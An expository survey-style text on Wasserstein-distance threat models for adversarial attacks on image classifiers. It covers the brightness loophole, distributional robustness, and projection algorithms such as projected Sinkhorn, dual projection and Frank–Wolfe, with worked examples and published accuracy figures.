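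Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this on people in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. Participants strengthened a change to a picture until they could just notice it. In one comparison, both changes altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat, one at random pixels and the other around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every L-p norm. The 42 participants who passed the attention checks noticed the change around the eyes at a median strength of 37 brightness levels and the random one at 62.

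Researchers keep using these norms largely out of convention. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and about half of those did so because earlier papers had. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, acknowledges that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Duhme, Eilers and Jiang still describe p = 1, 2 and infinity as the default choices, but they found that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

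### The cheapest way to move brightness

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats a pixel's brightness as mass that can move to other pixels. The distance between two images is the least total work needed to turn one into the other, where the work of each move is the amount of mass times the distance it travels.

A transport plan Π is a table with one row and one column per pixel. The entry Π_ij is the amount of mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Π_ii is the amount that stays at pixel i. A second table, the cost matrix C, gives the cost C_ij of moving one unit of mass from i to j. For an original image x and a new image z, the distance is

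W(x, z) = min over Π of Σ_ij Π_ij · C_ij

subject to Π_ij ≥ 0 and

Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every pixel i
Σ_i Π_ij = z_j for every pixel j

The first constraint requires each row to sum to the brightness of the original pixel, so the plan can't create or lose mass at the source. The second requires each column to sum to the brightness of the new pixel, so the mass that arrives produces the new image. Both constraints can hold only if the two images have the same total brightness.

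Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use the straight-line distance between pixel positions as the transport cost. The cost per unit of mass is 1 for a move to the next pixel in the same row or column and about 1.41 for a move to a diagonal neighbour. They also scale each image so that its pixel values add up to 1, so mass is measured as a share of the image's total.

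### Six pixels in a row

Consider a row of six pixels:

original: (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Suppose an attacker moves the mass on the second pixel one place to the right, which gives (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Half the mass travels a distance of 1, so the transport cost is 0.5. The attacker could produce the same image by moving the first pixel's mass two places to the right and the second pixel's mass one place to the left, at a cost of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum cost over all plans that produce the image, which is 0.5 here.

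Now suppose the attacker greys the row to (0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The first two pixels each lose 0.1. One optimal plan moves 0.05 from the first pixel to each of the third and fourth, and 0.05 from the second to each of the fifth and sixth. These amounts move 2, 3, 3 and 4 places, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 3 + 4) = 0.6.

| Change | New row | Wasserstein | L-infinity | L2 |
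|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move half the mass one pixel | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Grey the row | (0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

The move is the larger change under the L-p norms, by a factor of five under L-infinity and four under L2. The greying is slightly larger under the Wasserstein distance because, although it shifts less mass, it shifts that mass three pixels on average.

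For a single row, running totals give a quick check of these figures. The totals are 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the original and 0.4, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95, 1 for the greyed row. The difference at each position is the mass that must cross from that pixel to the next, and the differences add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.6.

The Wasserstein distance and L-p norms also respond differently to how far mass moves. If all the mass starts on the first pixel and moves one, two or five places, the Wasserstein distance is 1, 2 or 5. The L2 distance is 1.41 in all three cases, because the bright pixel no longer overlaps its old position after the first step.

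The Wasserstein distance is much harder to compute than an L-p norm, which needs one pass over the pixels. A transport plan for a grey MNIST digit has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, and one for a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 2.5 billion.

### The threat model and a radius of 0.1

Wong and colleagues proposed using the Wasserstein distance to limit adversarial examples. The attacker may submit any image in the Wasserstein ball, the set of all images within distance ρ of the original. In colour images, mass can move only within its own colour channel, so it can't move from red to blue.

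A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, or 1% by ten. Any mass that moves must travel at least one pixel, so the attacker can never move more than 10% of the total.

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) states the same limit without rescaling the image, by capping the total cost at ρ times the image's total brightness. For example, a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5, has a total brightness of 512, so a radius of ρ = 0.1 allows a cost of up to 51.2.

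This image also shows how different the Wasserstein and L-infinity limits are. An attacker can turn one pixel fully white by taking 0.125 from each of its four neighbours. That moves 0.5 units of mass by one pixel, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.5/512, or about 0.001. The change uses a hundredth of the Wasserstein budget, but its L-infinity size of 0.5 is 16 times the common L-infinity budget of 0.031.

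The attacker could instead darken every pixel in the left half by 0.031 and brighten every pixel in the right half by the same amount. This change just fits the L-infinity budget, but it moves 3.1% of the mass by 16 pixels on average, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.5, five times the radius. As with L2 and L-infinity, neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

The limit also affects what the perturbations look like. In an image of a handwritten digit, the black background has no mass to move, and brightening its far corners would require moving mass a long way from the digit. Wong and colleagues found that Wasserstein perturbations follow the strokes of the digit, while L-infinity perturbations also change the background.

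Wasserstein balls are convex, meaning that if two images are in the ball, so is every blend of them. Blending their two transport plans in the same proportions gives a plan whose rows still add up to the original image and whose columns add up to the blended image. Its transport cost is a weighted average of the two plans' costs, which are both at most ρ, so it is at most ρ too. A set of rotated or shifted images isn't convex, because a blend of two rotated pictures is a double exposure, not another rotated picture. Convexity makes the projection step in PGD well defined, because every image then has exactly one nearest point in the set.

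Some work uses Wasserstein distances of a higher order k, which penalise long moves more heavily. They raise each distance travelled to the power k before adding up the costs, then take the k-th root of the total. Under order 1, moving 10% of the mass by one pixel and moving 1% by ten pixels both cost 0.1. Under order 2, the first costs √(0.1 × 1²) ≈ 0.32 and the second costs √(0.01 × 10²) = 1.

### A flaw in the first definition

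Scaling every image to a total of 1 removes any difference in overall brightness. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) showed that this leaves a large gap in the definition by dividing all the pixel values in the MNIST test images by 30. The six-pixel row above would become (0.017, 0.017, 0, 0, 0, 0), and scaling it back to a total of 1 would return the original row. The Wasserstein distance between the two is therefore zero, so the dimmed image is allowed at any radius.

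Yet the dimming caused an 86% error rate on the test set for a model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. The attack needed no gradients or queries.

This result counts against the definition more than against the model. After division by 30, even a fully white stroke has a brightness of about 8 out of 255, so a person might see little more than a black square. The flaw doesn't invalidate the original attack results. Hu and colleagues note that the attack by Wong and colleagues restored each image's original total brightness after every projection, so it never used the loophole.

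Their corrected ball adds the missing conditions:

B(x, ρ) = { x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ρ, Σ_i x′_i = Σ_i x_i, and 0 ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 for every i }

The new image must have the same total brightness as the original, and each pixel must stay in the valid range. The second condition is necessary because moving mass onto a bright pixel can push its value above 1. Clipping the pixel to 1 afterwards does not increase the L-p distance from the original image, but it can increase the Wasserstein distance.

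Suppose a row of pixels is (1.0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), with a total of 2. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 uses all of it by moving 0.2 from the second pixel to the first, which gives (1.2, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). Clipping the first pixel to 1.0 then removes 0.2 units of mass, which raises the last pixel's share of the total from 25% to 28%. After the original and clipped rows are each scaled to a total of 1, the distance between them is 0.17, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. The corrected definition includes the pixel range in the ball, so an attack has to satisfy both limits together.

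Because the corrected ball fixes total brightness, the threat model excludes ordinary changes in lighting. Dimming a whole photograph by 1% changes no pixel value by more than 0.01, but the dimmed photograph is outside the ball at every radius. A full account of the changes that a classifier should withstand would need a separate limit for brightness.

### Distances of natural changes

Hu and colleagues measured both distances for ordinary changes to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. They expressed translation size as a fraction of the image's width (28 pixels for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10) and blur strength as the filter's width in pixels.

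| Change | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation, 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
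| Blur, 5 pixels | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

The L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images can't exceed √3,072, or about 55, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some figures in the table are higher, so they must use another scale, and only their ratios are meaningful.

The Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Making a translation four times as large multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 4.2 on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10, but only doubles the L2 distance on both. Changes with the same Wasserstein distance can also have different L2 distances. On CIFAR-10, the 5° rotation and the 3-pixel blur both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.8, but the rotation's L2 distance is 2.6 times the blur's.

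These measurements weaken one common argument for the threat model. Wu and colleagues say that a slight translation or rotation usually causes only a small change in Wasserstein distance. The change is small compared with moving brightness across the whole image, but not compared with a radius of 0.1. Moving a whole digit by one pixel moves its centre of mass by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance must be at least 1. The smallest distance in the table is 0.3, three times the radius.

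Larger radii include some of these changes. Wong and colleagues used radii up to 2 on MNIST, where seven of the nine average distances are below 2. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at 0.53, which is below all nine. Within that radius, an attacker makes many small, local movements of brightness rather than shifting or rotating the picture.

A small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee that people will miss a change either. Sen and colleagues also tested an earth mover's distance and found that it didn't match what participants noticed. A change spread over the whole picture had to move much more mass than one in a small rectangle before people saw it. Of the measures in the study, the L-p norm with p = 3 varied least across just-noticeable changes. The result is a reason for caution about the threat model, but it isn't a direct test, because their formula treats each image as a histogram on a line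 and so doesn't measure movement across a two-dimensional picture.

### Moving a whole data distribution

Research on Wasserstein distributional robustness uses the same distance for a different purpose, and is easy to confuse with the Wasserstein threat model. In distributional robustness, the mass is probability and each position is an entire image. An attacker starts with a distribution of images, such as a test set in which every image has equal weight, and moves that weight to altered images. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) used this idea to train models against every data distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original.

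In distributional robustness, the distance that weight moves is the distance between the original and altered images, which recent studies usually measure with L-infinity. A one-pixel shift of a striped image therefore counts as just as large a change as before. Distributional robustness changes how the attacker can divide the budget among images, but it doesn't address the complaint that L-p norms ignore where the pixels are.

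Suppose a test set has N images and the attacker changes image i by a distance of r_i. For a distributional limit of order k, the condition is

( (1/N) · Σ_i r_i^k )^(1/k) ≤ ρ

At order 1, the average change must be at most ρ. At order 2, the limit applies to the square root of the average squared change, and as the order k goes to infinity, it applies to the largest change. Infinite order is therefore the usual threat model, in which each image can change by at most ρ. At finite orders, the attacker can change difficult images by more than ρ if it changes easy ones by less.

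For example, suppose four images are correctly classified and their nearest misclassified versions are at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. With ρ = 0.03, an attacker with a separate budget for each image can change the labels of the first two, so accuracy falls to 50%. At order 1, the attacker can divide a total of 0.12 among the four images. Changing the first three uses 0.07, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to move 56% of the fourth image's weight to its misclassified version, so accuracy falls to 11%. At order 2, the same calculation with squared distances gives an accuracy of 20%.

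Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found similar gaps on real networks. Their attack searches for the nearest misclassified version of each image, then calculates how best to divide the budget. The table gives the accuracy of one ResNet-18 per dataset, with ρ = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | Separate budgets | Shared, order 2 | Shared, order 1 |
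|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 58.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 26.8% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

The shared budget lets the attacker change some images by much more than 8/255, the limit in the usual test. The fall from 58.5% to 12.9% therefore doesn't mean that the CIFAR-10 model is weaker than the usual test suggests.

Dividing the budget well makes an attack much stronger. W-PGD, an earlier distributional attack, reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 46.7% at order 2. Le and colleagues lowered this to 31.4% by running W-PGD at two budgets, refining the images it found, and choosing how much weight to move to each.

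They also proved that cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, can be lower for the worse of two models. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score. With ten classes, a model that gives the correct class 10.1% and every other class slightly less classifies the input correctly with a loss of 2.29, while a model that gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51% misclassifies it with a loss of only 0.71. Their theorem extends this to the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of distributions, where a model that the attacker can almost always fool may have a lower loss than one the attacker can never fool.

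Bai, He and colleagues (2025) studied a defence in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They took five CIFAR-10 models that already resisted ordinary L-infinity attacks and trained them for up to 20 more passes through the data on examples from a distributional attack of order 2. The attack's loss is flat for images that the model already misclassifies, so the attack does not perturb them further.

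With ρ = 8/255, accuracy under the distributional attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points across all five models. One model went from 43.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy under separate budgets rose by two to three points for the two models previously trained only on CIFAR-10, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three also trained on extra data. Bai and colleagues measured these gains with W-PGD, an attack that Le and colleagues later improved on, so the true distributional accuracies are probably lower.

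The approach also applies outside image classification. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) shares one budget among simulated price paths to test neural networks that manage financial risk. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the search over distributions with a search for a single function that moves every training example to its adversarial version.

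## Finding adversarial images within a Wasserstein budget

The first attacks built for the Wasserstein ball are white-box and use the model's gradient in projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient step is as easy as before, but projecting back to the nearest allowed image is much harder, and most of the research has gone into making this projection fast and accurate.

### Why projection is hard here

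Suppose a gradient step leads to an image w outside the limit. Under L-infinity, the attacker clips each pixel to within ρ of its original value. Under L2, the attacker shrinks the whole change to length ρ:

z = x + ρ · (w − x) / ‖w − x‖

Each takes one pass over the pixels. The Wasserstein ball has no such formula, because even measuring the distance from x to a single candidate image means searching for the cheapest transport plan. The attacker has to find the nearest allowed image z and a plan Π that produces it at the same time:

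minimise ½‖w − z‖² over z and Π, subject to
Π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j Π_ij = x_i, Σ_i Π_ij = z_j and Σ_ij Π_ij · C_ij ≤ ρ

Here x is the original image, scaled so that its pixels sum to 1, and C_ij is the distance from pixel i to pixel j. A grey image with d pixels has d² possible moves, so an MNIST digit gives a problem with 614,656 unknowns. PGD has to solve a new problem of this size after every gradient step on every image, and general-purpose solvers are too slow for that.

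The attacker could shrink the whole change until it fits the budget, as under L2. That would give an allowed image but usually not the nearest one, because it reduces short moves by the same proportion as long ones, which use more of the budget.

### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the projection faster by solving a slightly different problem. They added an entropy term to the quantity to minimise:

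½‖w − z‖² + γ · Σ_ij Π_ij · log Π_ij

The new sum is lower when each pixel spreads its mass over many destinations, and γ sets how much this counts. With the extra term, the problem has a single best plan of a simple form:

Π_ij = a_i · e^(−ψ·C_ij) · b_j

There are now 2d + 1 unknowns instead of d²: one number a_i for each pixel that sends mass, one number b_j for each pixel that receives it, and a penalty ψ on distance. If ψ is 2 and everything else is equal, the mass that moves one pixel is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times the mass that stays in place, and the mass that moves two pixels is about 0.02 times the mass that stays in place.

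The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, updates the three sets of unknowns in turn:

1. Set each a_i so that pixel i sends out exactly the mass it has: a_i = x_i / Σ_j e^(−ψ·C_ij) · b_j
2. Set each b_j so that the mass arriving at pixel j equals its new brightness, which at the solution is z_j = w_j − γ · log b_j. With A_j = Σ_i a_i · e^(−ψ·C_ij), this gives log b_j = w_j/γ − Lambert( (A_j/γ) · e^(w_j/γ) ), where Lambert(y) is the number u for which u·e^u = y.
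3. Move the price towards the value at which the plan costs exactly ρ: ψ ← max( 0, ψ + (Σ_ij Π_ij·C_ij − ρ) / Σ_ij Π_ij·C_ij² )

The third update raises the penalty on moving mass when the plan is over budget and lowers it when the plan is under. The algorithm repeats all three updates until the values converge. Its name comes from Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until they add up to given totals. The first two updates work in much the same way.

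Each round still involves every pair of pixels. Wong and colleagues therefore let mass move only within a 5 × 5 window around its starting pixel, which is called local transport. With a k × k window, each pixel has k² possible destinations, so the work per round falls from the order of d² to d·k². For an MNIST digit, the plan shrinks from 614,656 entries to at most 19,600. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, with mass moving only within each colour channel, it shrinks from 7.6 billion entries to 3.8 million.

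Every image found this way is still inside the Wasserstein ball, because a transport plan that obeys the window is also valid without it. But the window rules out some perturbations. Hu and colleagues point out that a 5 × 5 window can't represent a shift of the whole picture by more than two pixels.

At a radius of 0.1, the attack by Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. This showed that ordinary networks are vulnerable under this threat model. Later attacks caused the same drop in accuracy at a much smaller radius.

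### Why the approximate projection stops short

The entropy term rewards plans that move mass in several directions at once. Some of these moves cancel out, but they all count towards the budget.

If two neighbouring pixels start at (0.5, 0.5), a gradient step might change them to (0.2, 0.8). With a budget of 0.1, the exact projection moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the second and gives (0.4, 0.6). With γ = 0.63, the best plan under the entropy term moves 0.08 from the first pixel to the second and 0.02 back. This uses the full budget but gives (0.44, 0.56), which is only 0.06 from the original.

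Wu and colleagues measured this error on two random 20 × 20 pixel images separated by a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. They projected the second image onto balls around the first, then used an exact solver to measure the projected image's distance from the first.

| Radius | Correct distance | Largest γ | Middle γ | Smallest γ that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.402 | 0.437 |
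| 1.0 | 0.797 | 0.356 | 0.498 | 0.555 |

With a radius of 0.5, the projected image should lie on the edge of the ball, but it ended up as close as 0.267 to the original. With a radius of 1.0, the second image was already inside the ball, so a correct projection would have left it unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn moved it more than halfway back to the original at the largest γ.

Lowering γ makes the projection more accurate but slower. In the first test, the number of rounds rose from 28 to 205, and a still smaller γ caused numerical errors. One likely source of these errors is the factor e^(w_j/γ) in the second update, which grows rapidly as γ shrinks.

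The error is worst when w is close to x, because the squared distance between w and z is then tiny for any sensible z and the entropy term dominates. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a uniform image that the attacker hasn't changed. The right plan leaves all the mass where it is, but it has the highest possible entropy term, so the algorithm tends to spread the mass instead. The size of the term at that plan also grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels, which helps explain why larger images need a smaller γ.

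This hampers PGD because, after a small gradient step, the projection moves the image back towards the original, often by more than the step had gained. Wu and colleagues found that the attack hardly reduced accuracy with step sizes of 0.01 or less. With steps of 0.1 or 1.0 it made progress, but its path was noisy. In a check on 100 MNIST digits with a radius of 0.5, the images it produced were on average only 0.11 from the originals, so the attack used less than a quarter of its budget.

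### Clipping and the constrained version

The attack by Wong and colleagues also clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each projection. Clipping is harmless under L-p limits but can increase the Wasserstein distance, as the previous section showed. Hu and colleagues found that the original attack rarely left the ball despite the clipping, because it often used less than half its budget. When they strengthened the attack so that it reached the edge of the ball, clipping put the images over budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases.

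Their repair, constrained Sinkhorn, adds the pixel limit to the projection itself. If the original image has a total brightness of M, then a pixel in the scaled image can hold at most r = 1/M. The algorithm gains one more unknown per pixel, φ_j, which is a charge for exceeding this cap:

φ_j = max( 0, (w_j − r)/γ − log b_j )
z_j = w_j − γ · (log b_j + φ_j)

If pixel j would stay below the cap without φ_j, then φ_j is zero and the update is the same as before. Otherwise φ_j is just large enough to make z_j equal r, and the second update becomes b_j = r/A_j, so pixel j receives exactly r units of mass. The algorithm stops only when the plan is at most 1% over budget and the total mass is within 0.01 of 1.

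The additional constraint makes the projection converge more slowly. In an MNIST test, the run time rose from 34 to 78 minutes. Successive PGD images are similar, so Hu and colleagues started each projection from the final values of the previous one, which cut the run time to 38 minutes.

Hu and colleagues also changed the gradient step in two ways. Wong and colleagues had used the sign of the gradient, which changes every pixel by the same amount. Hu and colleagues made each change proportional to the gradient, as in L2 attacks, and used much larger steps, which could change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. A likely reason the first change helps is that the sign discards information about which pixels matter most, and the attacker needs that information because every unit of mass moved uses up some of the budget.

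Published code by Hu and colleagues raises the radius in small steps and records the value at which the model first misclassifies each image. On a standard MNIST model, the average radius was 0.443 for the original attack, 0.460 with only the constraint added, and 0.135 with both the constraint and the new gradient steps.

Most of that gain came from using the gradient's magnitude. In a test at a radius of about 0.13 on a model trained to resist the original attack, larger steps lowered accuracy only from 94% to 88%. Replacing the gradient's sign with the full gradient lowered it to 39%.

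### Exact projection with one price

Wu and colleagues instead removed the entropy term from the projection. Their attack searches over transport plans and treats the adversarial image as a by-product, obtained by adding up each column of the plan:

maximise L( column sums of Π ), subject to Π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j Π_ij = x_i and Σ_ij Π_ij · C_ij ≤ ρ

where L is the model's loss. The gradient for Π_ij is simply the gradient for pixel j, because mass that arrives at j has the same effect wherever it came from. The column constraint has disappeared, and this makes the projection much simpler. Let G be the plan after a gradient step. The attacker needs the closest allowed plan to G.

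If the attacker replaces the budget with a penalty ψ on distance, the rows no longer affect one another. For each row i, the algorithm subtracts ψ·C_ij from each entry j, then finds the closest row of non-negative numbers that adds up to x_i by subtracting one constant from all the entries and setting any negative results to zero. Sorting the entries makes this constant easy to find.

Only the Lagrange multiplier for the Wasserstein budget remains unknown, and increasing it never raises the plan's transport cost. The algorithm can therefore find it by bisection, which halves an interval of possible values at each step. Wu and colleagues call this dual projection.

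For example, take a pixel with brightness 0.5 followed by two black pixels, and a total transport budget of 0.1. The two black pixels have no mass to send. The first row of the transport plan starts as (0.5, 0, 0), and a gradient step changes it to (0.5, 0.2, 0.4). The third entry grows most because brightening the third pixel would raise the loss most. Suppose the right penalty per unit of transport is between 0 and 0.4.

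| Price tried | Row after subtracting the price | Closest row with total 0.5 | Cost | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | (0.50, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.50, 0, 0) | 0 | lower the price |
| 0.10 | (0.50, 0.10, 0.20) | (0.40, 0, 0.10) | 0.2 | raise the price |
| 0.15 | (0.50, 0.05, 0.10) | (0.45, 0, 0.05) | 0.1 | stop |

The result moves 0.05 units of mass by two pixels, which uses the whole budget. In the experiments, bisection typically took 15 steps to find the budget's Lagrange multiplier to within 0.0001. Projected Sinkhorn needed between 33 and 116 rounds, depending on the dataset and γ.

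The method projects the transport plan exactly. This differs from projecting the image, but both versions of PGD work on the same overall problem because the allowed plans produce exactly the images in the ball. As a check, Wu and colleagues used dual projection inside a longer optimisation to project the two random 20 × 20 images from the earlier test, and obtained the correct distances of 0.500 and 0.797.

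### The Frank–Wolfe attack

Their second attack avoids projection altogether. The Frank–Wolfe method, an older technique for optimisation under constraints, repeats two steps:

1. Find the allowed plan Π̂ that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, with slopes equal to the current gradient.
2. Move part of the way towards it: Π ← (1 − η)·Π + η·Π̂, with η = 2/(t + 1) in round t.

A weighted average of two allowed transport plans is also allowed, so the attack stays within the Wasserstein ball. The step size η follows a schedule fixed in advance, so the attacker doesn't need to tune it.

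The first step is a linear problem, and a penalty ψ on distance again lets us solve each row separately. Let H_ij be minus the gradient for pixel j. For a given ψ, each pixel i should send all its mass to the destination j with the lowest H_ij + ψ·C_ij. But the optimal solution may split a pixel's mass between two destinations that tie at that ψ.

Wu and colleagues give an example with one unit of mass, which can stay put (H = 1) or move by one pixel (H = −1), and a budget of 0.5. The best plan moves half of the mass. If the penalty on movement is below 2, all the mass moves, which exceeds the budget, and if it is above 2, none does. At exactly 2, every split gives the same penalized objective, so the penalty doesn't determine the plan, and a small rounding error can produce an image outside the ball.

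They solve this by adding an entropy term to the linear problem, which gives

Π̂_ij = x_i · e^(−(H_ij + ψ·C_ij)/γ) / Σ_m e^(−(H_im + ψ·C_im)/γ)

With γ = 0.001, the share that moves in the example is 73% at a transport penalty of 1.999, 50% at 2 and 27% at 2.001. Because the share now changes smoothly, bisection can find a penalty that fits the budget.

This does less harm than the similar-looking shortcut that weakened projected Sinkhorn. Wu and colleagues scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which keeps H much larger than γ. They also cite a proof that, for linear problems of this kind, the error shrinks exponentially as γ falls. A small γ also doesn't slow the bisection.

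### Pixel values above white

Neither of these attacks keeps pixels within the valid range during the search. In the check on 100 MNIST digits with a radius of 0.5, PGD with dual projection produced pixel values as high as 4.1 (white is 1). In the worst digit, 16% of the mass was above the limit.

Wu and colleagues therefore run a correction that finds a nearby plan with no column total above 1. It alternates between bisection on the penalty weight for distance and gradient steps on a separate penalty weight for each pixel whose total exceeds 1. This takes a few hundred rounds, so they apply it only once, at the end of the attack.

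The correction makes the attacks weaker, so results without it overstate what an attacker can do with real images. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, accuracy under dual projection rose from 42.6% to 63.4%, because digits contain many white pixels that can't take more mass. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.005, it rose from 0.2% to 3.4%.

### Results on standard models

Wu and colleagues attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Wong and colleagues had used, and a ResNet-50 on the first 100 ImageNet validation images. All the attacks used 5 × 5 local transport. The table gives adversarial accuracy, with a dash for numerical failure. It shows projected Sinkhorn at two values of γ, and the larger is the original setting on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

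| Dataset and radius | No attack | Sinkhorn, larger γ | Sinkhorn, smaller γ | PGD, dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 98.9% | 40.1% | – | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 94.8% | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8% | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
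| ImageNet, 0.001 | 72.0% | 68.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 72.0% | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

At a radius of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, dual projection left 3.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 65.6% for the better version of projected Sinkhorn. The comparison favours projected Sinkhorn, because Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to apply the final correction to its images, so they let those images break the pixel limit.

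On ImageNet, the network still classified 7 of the 100 images correctly. The sample is small, and a figure such as 38.1% can't come from exactly 100 images, so the Sinkhorn runs may have used a slightly different set. The gap of about 30 percentage points is too large for that to matter much.

Frank–Wolfe is slightly weaker than PGD with dual projection but faster. On the graphics processor in the main tests, one round of dual projection took a fifth to a seventh as long as one round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as long on ImageNet. Frank–Wolfe was two to three times faster than dual projection. These speeds depend on hardware, and on another processor projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round than dual projection on ImageNet.

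The better projection accounts for only part of the accuracy gap. In these tests, projected Sinkhorn used only the sign of the gradient, while dual projection also used its magnitude. Hu and colleagues had found that switching from the sign to the full gradient makes a large difference by itself.

The MNIST results from Hu and colleagues suggest that an approximate projection can work well with the right steps. The accuracies that Wu and colleagues report for dual projection at different radii imply that fooling the standard MNIST model takes an average radius of about 0.13. Hu and colleagues needed 0.135 on what appears to be the same model, even though they kept the entropy term. Their large steps move w far from x, where the squared distance outweighs the entropy term and the projection is more accurate.

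### Comparing radii between papers

A radius of 0.1 can mean different things in different papers, but Wu and colleagues set the same limit as Wong and colleagues, so their radii are directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, dual projection did about as much damage with a radius of 0.005 as the original attack did with 0.1, which is twenty times larger.

A radius of 0.005 allows very little movement. In a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values are all 0.5, the attacker could raise about 15 of them to 1 by taking 0.125 from each of their four neighbours.

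Hu and colleagues multiply most of the radii they list by the number of pixels, so a listed value of 100 for MNIST means 100/784, or about 0.13. For colour images, they scale each channel to sum to 1 and add the three distances. If an attacker moves 1% of the mass in every channel by one pixel, Hu and colleagues count a distance of 0.03, while Wu and colleagues count 0.01.

They also don't say whether the pixel count for CIFAR-10 includes the three colour channels. If the channels are equally bright, a listed value of 50 could mean about 0.016 or 0.005 in Wu and colleagues' units. This threefold uncertainty could change which attack looks stronger, so only MNIST allows a reliable comparison of the two.

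### Do the perturbations follow the picture?

Wong and colleagues noted that their perturbations trace the shapes in an image, and saw this as a difference from L-p attacks. Wu and colleagues argue that the effect comes mostly from the entropy term.

Consider a bright bar in a row of pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and suppose every pixel sends a tenth of its mass to each neighbour. The middle of the bar loses 0.2 and receives 0.2, so it stays the same. Each end of the bar loses 0.2 and receives only 0.1, and the black pixels next to it receive 0.1:

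(0, 0.1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0)

The change is a slight blur that outlines the bar but contains no information about the model. A strong entropy term encourages this kind of even spreading everywhere, so the perturbation shows up along the edges in the picture.

Experiments support this explanation. Dual projection and Frank–Wolfe with γ = 0.001 produced sparse perturbations that moved only a few pixels. When Wu and colleagues raised γ to 10 in the Frank–Wolfe attack, the perturbations showed outlines, including dog faces for ImageNet photographs. The attack and threat model were the same at both values of γ, so the stronger entropy term must have caused the difference.

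Their pictures of projected Sinkhorn are less direct evidence. To make the effect clear, they used smaller steps and 1,000 iterations. With the usual step size, the perturbations were often blurry and didn't always show clear shapes. The attack by Hu and colleagues also has an entropy term, so we can't settle the question from its pictures.

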